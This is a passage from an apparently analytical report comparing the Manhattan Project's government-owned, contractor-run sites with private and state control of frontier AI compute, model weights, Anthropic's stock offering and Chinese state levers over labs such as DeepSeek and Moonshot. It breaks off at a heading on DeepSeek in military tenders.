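In September 1945, the month after the war ended, DuPont asked Groves to find another operator for Hanford. It offered to stay until October 31, 1946. Groves called the decision "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", and Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, appealed personally to Carpenter, who politely declined.

General Electric took over in exchange for a new government-funded laboratory near its home plant at Schenectady, New York, where it could work on atomic power. DuPont returned in 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission wanted new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. This time it demanded full responsibility for the reactors and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the work. It ran the site until April 1989.

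Hanford stayed open after DuPont left. The government owned the reactors, the land and the plutonium, so it needed only a new operator, and General Electric was able to take over within a year. The loss of individual scientists did more harm. According to the Department of Energy, morale at Los Alamos was low, and so many people with experience of building weapons left after the war that the Army concluded the laboratory had temporarily lost the ability to keep the plutonium bomb ready for use. No other group knew how to assemble that bomb, and the Army fell back on the simpler uranium weapon, which used far more fissile material.

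### Oak Ridge and the 1947 handover

At Oak Ridge, Groves divided the work among several companies. Tennessee Eastman ran Y-12. Union Carbide, a chemical firm, ran K-25, a gas diffusion plant with 3,000 filtering stages. M. W. Kellogg designed K-25 through a secret subsidiary called Kellex. The plant was a third complete before Kellex had a working filter, or barrier.

Kellex judged which barrier was better, but only Groves could write off the government's investment in the earlier one. He had ordered a factory in Decatur, Illinois, to mass-produce a design from Columbia University. In November 1943 Kellex developed a better one and asked him to strip the factory and re-equip it, and Groves agreed.

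Even uranium came partly through private trade. Edgar Sengier, the head of a Belgian mining company in the Congo, had shipped about 1,250 metric tons of rich ore to New York before the Army sought any. The day after Groves took charge of the project, the Army's representative met Sengier and bought the ore at $1.60 a pound.

By January 1947 the main sites had these operators, as the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) listed them in its first report to Congress.

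| Government-owned site | Work | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Uranium-235, by magnets | Tennessee Eastman |
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Uranium-235, by gas diffusion | Carbide & Carbon Chemicals (Union Carbide) |
| Clinton Laboratories, Oak Ridge | Nuclear research | Monsanto |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium | General Electric |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapons research | University of California |
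| Argonne, near Chicago | Nuclear research | University of Chicago |

Contractors employed around nine in ten of the Manhattan Project's workers at the time of the transfer, according to two counts. The Commission reported that the Manhattan Engineer District had more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, and that its operating contractors had more than 50,000. Another breakdown, which is harder to trace to an original record, lists 254 officers, 1,688 enlisted men, 3,950 government workers and about 37,800 contractor employees, who made up about 87 percent of the total. The two counts of government staff are similar, but the counts of contractor staff differ by more than 12,000, perhaps because they cover different sites.

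That share overstates the role of private business because the contractors included universities, but it leaves out the suppliers and workshops that did occasional jobs. The number of employees is also a poor measure of control, because all 50,000 worked on something the government had ordered, and almost all of them worked on government property.

### From wartime contracts to a legal monopoly

The wartime arrangement depended on emergency powers that would expire when the war ended, and on secrecy that ended with the bombing of Hiroshima. After that, no ordinary American law stopped a company from building its own reactor. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, changed this in four ways.

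First, the Atomic Energy Commission took ownership of all fissile material in the country, including any that someone else had produced, and of nearly all plants that could make it in quantity. Second, Congress barred patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Third, Congress created a legal category, "restricted data", for information about atomic weapons, fissile material and its use to produce power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone, even a private physicist with no government contract, thought of it, and it stayed secret until the Commission released it. Someone who disclosed it in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Finally, the Commission could make fissile material itself or hire contractors to do so in its own plants, so the contract system survived.

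When the Atomic Energy Commission took over the project, an order reproduced by the Office of the Federal Register gave it the Secretary of War's special powers over the contracts it inherited. Staff had instructions to carry on as before, and General Electric and Union Carbide kept running their plants, now for the Commission.

Government ownership on this scale troubled conservatives. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the Commission's official history, describes the Senate hearings on David Lilienthal, Truman's choice as chairman. Lilienthal had led the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity producer that Senator Styles Bridges attacked as a departure from the American system of private property. Arthur Vandenberg, another leading Republican, reasoned that the nation had to keep atomic energy in public hands until countries agreed on international control,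 so Lilienthal's experience of public ownership was for the moment an asset. The committee approved Lilienthal eight to one, and the Senate later confirmed him.

Vandenberg justified the monopoly as a response to danger, which left room to loosen it for uses that seemed less dangerous. Congress did so in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies own and operate reactors under a government license, apply for access to some restricted data, and patent civilian inventions. The Commission kept title to fissile material and leased it to companies until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, and the state kept its monopoly on weapons throughout.

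Even after ownership had moved to private companies, the nuclear industry still wanted the protection that DuPont had demanded in 1942. Insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious reactor accident, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability and promised up to $500 million of government compensation per accident.

### Control in the American and Soviet projects

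By 1947, the two projects were nearly alike in ownership. Each state owned the plants and the bomb material, with small exceptions on the American side, such as the metal workshops. The Soviet state also owned the organizations that did the work, but the American government did not own DuPont and could not order the company to stay at the government's Hanford plant in peacetime.

Custody of uranium in the United States and the Soviet Union differed less in daily work than on paper. Employees of Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide handled American uranium and staff of state plants handled Soviet uranium, but both groups worked behind fences in closed towns. By 1945, more than 5,000 guards and police patrolled Oak Ridge and its borders. Under those conditions, a contractor could not have sold, moved or withheld the uranium it held.

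The American companies' influence was greatest in directing the work. Groves decided that plutonium would be produced, how urgently, and for what purpose, and DuPont decided how to produce it. Its engineers could overrule physicists, an authority Groves had promised them in advance. Kurchatov had no such promise, and neither did the managers of Soviet plants, whose proposals Beria's committee could reject. Neither DuPont nor Kurchatov had any say over how the bomb would be used.

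During the war, the president, the Secretary of War and Groves had the authority to stop the work. Most members of Congress approved the money without knowing what it was for. After 1946 Congress could question the Commission in public, reject its chairman and cut its budget. No Soviet institution outside the leadership had comparable power over the First Main Directorate. American companies and scientists were also free to leave the work, which Kapitsa had needed Stalin's permission to do. DuPont left without penalty, but General Electric took over the reactors it had run and kept making plutonium for the government.

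## Who holds frontier AI capability now, and why is it companies?

Companies ran Hanford and Oak Ridge, but the American government owned both sites and everything they made. In AI, companies own most of the computers as well as the models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports that in 2019 governments and universities owned about 60 percent of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers, and companies owned less than 40 percent. By 2025 companies owned about 80 percent and the public sector about 15 percent. The true shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines than public owners do.

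### Chips and money in the United States and China

The research group Epoch AI counts chips instead of supercomputers. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026), up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design.

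Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the leading American firms. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which may be numerous, and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. It also combines all buyers based in China, so it does not show the shares held by Alibaba, ByteDance and the others. It does not measure state ownership either, although the Chinese state holds shares in some laboratories.

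The gap in private investment is wider still. American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese total of $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). That tally excludes state funds and what established firms such as Alibaba spend on their own data centers. Yet American models led Chinese ones by less than three percentage points, according to The Next Web's (2026) account of the same report. Either China's laboratories get far more out of each dollar or the tally misses much of their money, and probably both.

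### Who owns the machines, and where the weights sit

A laboratory can own its computers, rent them or use a parent company's. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Laboratory | Computing power in use (million H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range | Who mainly owned the hardware |
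|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Itself, with outside investors in some sites |

The five medians add up to about 6 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Google implies a world total of around 20 million, so these laboratories were using roughly 30% of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest was used for other work, such as choosing which advertisements and posts to show people.

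A computer has to load a model's weights to run it, so the weights sit wherever the model runs. Google and Meta can keep theirs in their own data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent servers, so many copies of their weights must sit on machines that belong to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big cloud companies also sell access to both laboratories' models through their own services. Laboratories do not publish where their copies are, so these locations are inferred from how the models work.

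At Y-12, the government owned the plant and therefore decided what Tennessee Eastman made there, whereas Anthropic decides what to train on the servers it rents from Amazon and owns the result. Encryption and contract terms can also keep a cloud provider's staff from reading the model's weights. The provider can still physically switch the machines off, and sometimes has a legal right to end the lease. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

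The cloud company may not own all the computers and buildings it uses either. Microsoft rents some of the computing power it resells to its customers. Meta holds only a fifth of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease them from the joint owners. A government that wanted custody of one laboratory's models might have to deal with the laboratory, several cloud companies and the investors who own the buildings.

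### One year of AI spending against the Manhattan Project

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings, chips and other capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans to spend the most, about $220 billion.

Comparing that with the $2.2 billion the Manhattan Project had cost by the civilian handover in January 1947 means assuming that consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945 and that the project's busiest year took half of its total cost, which if anything is too high. American output was about $225 billion a year at the end of the war and is estimated here at $32 trillion for 2026. For the companies, the table uses the midpoint of their guidance.

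| | Manhattan Project | Four companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending at the time | $2.2 billion in total | $730 billion in one year |
| In 2026 dollars | About $40 billion | $730 billion |
| Spending in the peak year | $1.1 billion | $730 billion |
| Share of that year's US output | About 0.5 percent | About 2.3 percent |

On these assumptions, four companies will spend about 18 times as much in one year as the whole bomb project cost. As a share of the economy, their spending will be nearly five times the project's peak.

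The second ratio is fairer, but it still overstates AI's share. Some of the money is not for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and the rest went to other businesses, including retail and delivery. Some also leaves the United States, because these companies build data centers around the world and buy many chips made in Taiwan. Still, the two shares would match only if AI spending in the United States were about a fifth of the total.

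Other omissions have the opposite effect and make private spending look smaller. The four-company total leaves out wages and electricity, which the Manhattan figure includes, and every other spender. SpaceX alone plans to spend up to $88 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

The two sums also paid for different things. The government's plants produced bomb material for a single customer that never paid for it, so Groves never had to show that they would earn back their cost. Google can rent out a data center, use it to answer searches or train a model in it, and it expects servers to last six years. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Even so, Google, Amazon and Meta each spent more cash than they took in that quarter, and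 it is not yet clear whether the investment will pay for itself.

Finally, the four companies are rivals, and each is paying for its own version of much the same thing. Their combined spending shows how much money is going into the technology, but it is not the budget of one project, and nobody directs it as a whole.

### Why the capability grew in companies

An atomic bomb was useless until it was finished, and even then it had no lawful private buyer. By contrast, an AI model can earn money long before it is as good as its makers hope, and the company can use that revenue to develop the next model. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015, but it was selling access to its models by 2020.

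Customers now fund much of Anthropic's work. Nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.9 billion on computing. Less than a third of that spending went to serving paying customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

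Investors had given Anthropic far more money than customers had, but the company had spent little of it. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. So customers had probably paid for more of its spending up to then than investors had.

Internet companies also already had some of the facilities that frontier AI needs. Google and Meta needed AI chips to rank content and place advertisements, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rented out computing power from their data centers. They could buy more chips without being sure that frontier models would make money, because their other businesses could use the chips. By contrast, a plutonium reactor would have been worth almost nothing to DuPont, a chemical company, if plutonium had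 not worked in a bomb.

Pay matters as well. The Soviet bomb project rewarded its scientists with country houses and cars, and the American one paid salaries that the Manhattan District thought unjustified. Neither could offer a share of future profits, because there would be none. Anthropic employs about 5,300 people, and its stock offering was expected to make thousands of paper millionaires. The stakes of its seven founders were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A government that nationalized the company would have to find a substitute for those shares or rely on patriotism, as Groves partly did with DuPont.

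Governments and universities helped companies reach this position. The US Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and the National Science Foundation supported the Stanford research that led to Google's search engine. Canadian public money sustained research on neural networks, the method behind today's models, when few companies were interested. Universities trained most of the people the laboratories now compete to hire.

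Governments did not pay for scaling up AI. The United States spent about $20.4 billion on AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's report. Private investors put in 14 times as much in 2025 alone. The government total misses the earlier research that mattered most, but by the time models became expensive to train, the government was a minor source of money.

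The Stargate venture shows the usual division of roles. Its partners announced it at the White House in 2025 and planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centers by 2029. According to Stanford HAI, the money was to come from OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. Abu Dhabi's government backs MGX, so a foreign government had a stake in the venture, although the American government did not.

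### Anthropic's stock offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company sold 980 million of them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to 20 percent of the offering was for individual investors. Another $26 billion came from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven make chips or sell computing power, so much of their investment may return to them as orders.

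Four of the five laboratories in the table above now belong to publicly traded companies. The exception, OpenAI, reportedly plans to list in 2027. Press reports called Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only among independent laboratories, and only if the frontier excludes Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had listed in Hong Kong in January.

Selling shares gave Anthropic's new owners little say in the company. Its seven founders own about 10 percent of it, but a special class of shares gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, though by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule it. Google and Amazon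 hold shares without votes. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a small stake in Anthropic, but the seven founders will direct the company for as long as the special shares exist.

The offering also made public spending commitments that companies usually keep private. In its November 10 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 30, 2027, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The rest extend as late as 2045.

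Not all of the total is firmly committed. Eight days earlier, when it was $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). That left roughly $680 billion without such conditions. The total also overlaps with the cloud companies' capital spending, because Anthropic's payments to Google and Amazon are partly rent on data centers those companies are building. Adding the two would count some of the same buildings twice.

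Anthropic has little room to back out of several of the largest contracts. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave the Google and Amazon contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach, and it can also drop any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver.

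These minimums affect who can stop the work. DuPont left Hanford without paying anything, because the government had covered its costs from the start. If Anthropic stopped selling its models for a year, it would still owe about as much as it would have earned in that year at its third-quarter pace. It could pay, because it has well over $200 billion in cash and short-term investments, including the proceeds of the offering. A pause lasting until 2030 would probably bankrupt it unless its suppliers agreed to new terms, and most of those suppliers would lose money by agreeing.

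### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights hands custody of the model to everyone who downloads them, which a stock offering does not do. The company may keep the copyright, and it still decides what to build next. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. R1 briefly matched the best American model the following month, according to The Next Web.

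DeepSeek cannot recall those copies. If Beijing ordered the company to withdraw R1, it could stop offering the model, but American cloud companies could keep running it. Washington would have a similar problem with an American company's open-weight model once people abroad had copied it. The United States also could not take back the Smyth Report after publishing it in 1945, but the report's readers still had to build a plant, while someone with a copy of R1 already has the finished product.

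Running a published AI model takes chips. A small business can rent enough for its own use, but serving millions of people takes a large data center, and a handful of companies own most of those. A government could therefore press the cloud companies to stop hosting a published model, but it would have much less power over an organization that kept a copy on its own machines.

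## What power does the Chinese state already have over its AI companies?

The Chinese state does not own any leading AI laboratory the way the Soviet state owned Design Bureau No. 11. None of the five leading start-ups began as a state company, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate records. The party-state (the Communist Party and the government it directs) still has considerable power over these companies without using emergency or wartime laws. Different agencies hold that power, and each can affect only part of a laboratory's work.

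### Party organizations and special shares

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any workplace with three or more party members, and Chinese law requires companies to provide the conditions the organization needs to operate. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it usually has no such formal role, so its influence depends on how much the managers fear the authorities.

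In April 2018, regulators ordered ByteDance, which created TikTok, to shut down a popular joke app. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized in public and promised to strengthen Communist Party work inside the company. The order came from regulators rather than the company's party committee, so the episode is better evidence that the government can stop a product than that the party directs companies from within. WireScreen notes that only seven of the 52 people on a 2025 roster of China's AI leaders were party members. The seven were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive.

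Special management shares give the state more definite power. These stakes are small, often 1 percent, but carry rights far beyond their size. In April 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines the constitutions and contracts of firms such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and iFlytek. It finds that the state typically holds a minority stake and influences strategic decisions through board seats and preferred shares, while the founders run the business from day to day.

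### Registration, data and chips

Chinese regulators can stop a public generative AI service before its launch. Rules in force since August 15, 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, after the government approved it. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they give regulators little control over what a laboratory trains or uses internally.

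Data law gives officials a reason to inspect an AI laboratory. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, the government classifies data by the harm a leak could do and applies the strictest rules to "core data" and "important data". In September 2026 the cyberspace regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading start-up, had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's model, Claude. The details are uncertain because the source, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), relays a report by the American site Gizmodo. A 2017 law also obliges organizations to assist state intelligence work.

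Beijing can also influence which chips a laboratory uses. Donald Trump said in 2026 that China had broadly refused to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip because "they want to develop their own", according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Trump is not a neutral source on Chinese trade policy, but DeepSeek's behavior is consistent with his claim. The company is moving more of its training to chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, though it still relies on Nvidia for the most complex work, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. This continued reliance suggests that China cannot yet fully replace foreign chips. Washington also restricts which chips can go to China, so both governments have power over the supply.

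### Foreign buyers, foreign money and travel

Manus, an AI company, started in China and then moved to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion, and Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, cites a Financial Times report that officials, while investigating, barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China. Moving the company's legal home did not protect the deal, because the authorities could still stop its founders at the border.

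In late April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other government bodies told the AI developers ByteDance, Moonshot and StepFun to reject American capital unless they had clearance. Many Chinese start-ups had raised foreign money through holding companies in the Cayman Islands, which file nothing in China. StepFun dismantled this arrangement the same month under pressure from regulators, and Moonshot was reportedly considering doing the same. Dismantling it brings a company's whole ownership under Chinese law.

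Travel limits have also tightened. In 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal. By May 2026, Bloomberg's sources said, some staff at private firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. Officials chose these staff for their importance to the country rather than their rank. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. These reports all rest on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the limits affect.

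The restrictions resemble the Soviet decision in 1934 to keep Pyotr Kapitsa from returning to Cambridge. But the Chinese state does not assign the engineers it keeps in the country to a particular laboratory, and they can still leave their employer. Luo Fuli, who helped develop DeepSeek's V3 model, left to lead the AI division of the electronics company Xiaomi, and her colleague Guo Daya went to ByteDance, according to the newsletter CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*.

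On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed extending the government's control from people and companies to the models themselves. The proposal would add 23 AI technologies to China's long-standing catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, when the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

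The draft would require a company to get a license before exporting the core technology of certain models trained on important data, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The requirement would cover models that have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the exports the draft would ban outright, including large models trained on core data and offered as services. The commerce ministry justified the rules as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Foreign customers could still use a Chinese model through a software connection to the company's own servers, as Reuters reports in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter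 grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The licensing rules were only a proposal, with comments due by November 15, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Companies must register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The last condition would cover a sale like that of Manus. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim registration system, and interprets this one as a way for Beijing to collect information before deciding what to license.

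Within a week, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Registration gives officials a chance to stop a release before the weights are public. So far there is little sign that they want to block open models, since the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises automatic licenses for other open-source exports.

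### DeepSeek's investors

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, and for years refused outside investors. He strengthened his control of the company shortly before letting them in. According to corporate records described by CIW, DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan on April 27, 2026, and Liang subscribed the entire increase. His direct stake rose from 1 percent to 34 percent, and a partnership he controls held the rest.

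In June the company raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation of over $50 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan. The internet company Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, but neither received a vote. Most outside investors put their money into a limited partnership in which Liang alone made the decisions, and they could not sell for five years.

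The state received different terms. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund bought its stake in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights and no five-year wait, according to the news site The Information. Reuters relayed that report in *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* (The Standard) but could not verify it. In *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* (reprinted by Mint), the Wall Street Journal's sources confirmed the partnership, the five-year limit and the fund's direct investment. The voting right therefore has weaker support than the rest of the account. The Journal's sources also said that the fund had considered leading the round but invested only about $150 million.

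WireScreen calculates that in August 2026 the fund owned 0.28 percent of DeepSeek's Chinese company and Liang owned 81.6 percent. Liang could outvote the fund in any ordinary shareholder vote. The fund could have more influence if its stake came with a veto or a board seat, as ByteDance's special share did with a board seat, but the full terms are not public. As a direct shareholder, the fund can at least ask to see the company's accounts.

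DeepSeek's second round brought in far more state money. The company reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, and state capital made up as much as 27 percent of that money, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, an article in the business newspaper Yicai. DeepSeek had not confirmed the amounts, but the corporate register names the 31 new investors, including the state telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom. They hold their stakes through another partnership under Liang's control and have no votes, according to 杭州网's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026), a report on a Hangzhou news site.

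That partnership owns about 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. If 27 percent of the partnership's money came from the state, state investors acquired an interest of about 4.7 percent in DeepSeek, nearly 17 times what the national fund held in August. Liang's share would have fallen to about two-thirds, assuming he did not buy or sell. The state gained a larger claim on DeepSeek's profits but, as far as the published terms show, no additional votes.

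Shareholding is thus a small part of the government's power over DeepSeek. The company's staff are among those who need permission to go abroad. Some began handing over their passports in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Bloomberg's May 2026 article, as reprinted in The Straits Times, mentions travel approval at DeepSeek but not the surrender of passports, so the passport claim is less certain. DeepSeek also plans to list its shares in Shanghai, which requires approval from Chinese regulators.

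### State money in Moonshot

In August 2026 WireScreen found that 18 government bodies indirectly held a combined 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company. The company's register lists no government bodies among its 13 direct shareholders, which include Tencent and the founder, Yang Zhilin, who holds 51.8 percent. WireScreen found the government stakes by tracing the shareholders' owners, and then the owners of those owners.

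The calculation multiplies the stakes at each step, so if a city government owns half of a fund that owns 10 percent of a company, the city's traced stake is 5 percent. The national social security fund was the largest government holder in Moonshot, at 7.4 percent, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau at 2.7 percent. A district office was among the smallest holders, at 0.1 percent. WireScreen counted state enterprises and government investment funds separately, at 4.5 percent and 3.6 percent, and did not add them to the total.

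These figures measure a financial interest in the Chinese operating company. They do not cover the parent company abroad and show little about voting power. A pension fund that invests through a partnership normally leaves decisions to the partnership's manager, and the 18 bodies may never have discussed Moonshot with each other. WireScreen warns that ownership and control are different. By WireScreen's figures, the state had a far larger financial interest in Moonshot than in DeepSeek, but it had a reported vote only in DeepSeek.

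State investment has grown quickly across the industry. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data that Fortune reported in May 2026. Shanghai state funds joined StepFun's funding round in January 2026.

### The state as platform manager

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in The Wire China that the Chinese government manages technology companies much as a large online marketplace manages its sellers. The marketplace attracts sellers with favorable terms, sets the rules for how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. In Zhang's account, the government uses subsidies, regulation and exit controls together in a similar way. She and S. Alex Yang of London Business School call this system "platform state capitalism".

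On this account, officials invested in DeepSeek mainly to help the companies around it. The national AI fund started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third phase of China's semiconductor fund, and is meant to make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers. If DeepSeek designs its models to run well on Huawei's chips, developers who use those models have a reason to buy the chips. Zhang considers this approach more sophisticated than the usual subsidy for a national champion, though critics point to waste in earlier state chip funds.

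Zhang's account explains the travel limits and the pressure on foreign sales well, since both make it harder to leave. It explains the DeepSeek investment less well. DeepSeek was working with Huawei before the state fund bought its shares. Zhang wrote before the size of the stake was known, and about $150 million could not have bought much influence over a company whose founder was investing $3 billion of his own. DeepSeek also had another reason to cooperate, because American restrictions limited its access to Nvidia's best chips.

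Cheng and Lim reach a related conclusion from company documents. They argue that local governments mostly use money to persuade AI companies to follow national priorities, and that companies help shape the rules, contrary to the common picture of command from the top. But their paper dates from 2025, before Beijing told companies to refuse American money and Bloomberg reported the wider limits on travel abroad. Those are orders backed by penalties, even if officials use them selectively.

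### What the army buys

The Chinese government can also influence AI companies as a customer, and military-civil fusion is meant to make the army a bigger customer of civilian firms. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most detailed evidence on whether it works. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou used keyword searches and language models to collect 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army published from January 2023 to December 2024, and checked a sample by hand. They counted a wide range of contracts as AI-related, including those for language models, drones, logistics systems and smart factories.

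The study identified 1,560 organizations that won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues then studied only those with two or more, and credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent where the company's website named one. This left 338 organizations. Most of those removed had won a single contract, but some were merged with others in the same group.

Of the 338, the study classes 243 as nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions, but the state-owned enterprises won the more valuable contracts.

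| Type of supplier (among the 338) | Total value of contracts with a published price | Average value | Contracts without a published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21 percent |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22 percent |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36 percent |

Eleven of the 15 organizations with the most contracts were still established defense suppliers, either state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes military radar and other electronics, had the most of any state enterprise, with 90. The only nontraditional vendor with 20 or more was iFlytek Digital, whose contracts included a speech processing and translation system. The company has close ties to iFlytek, which helped build the state's voice surveillance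 system.

The notices exclude classified purchases, and some notices from early 2023 are missing. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many companies that do not report state ownership almost certainly have indirect ties to the state. They do not claim that military-civil fusion caused private firms to win contracts, because they have no comparable figures from before the policy.

All the contracts with a published price came to only $535.5 million over two years, less than a fifth of what Liang put into DeepSeek in one round. Even if secret contracts were several times larger, the army would still be a minor source of money for a leading laboratory. Government work does not necessarily bring valuable data either. Cheng and Lim found that contracts tightly restrict how suppliers may use government data, and that companies often train on other material.

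### DeepSeek in military tenders

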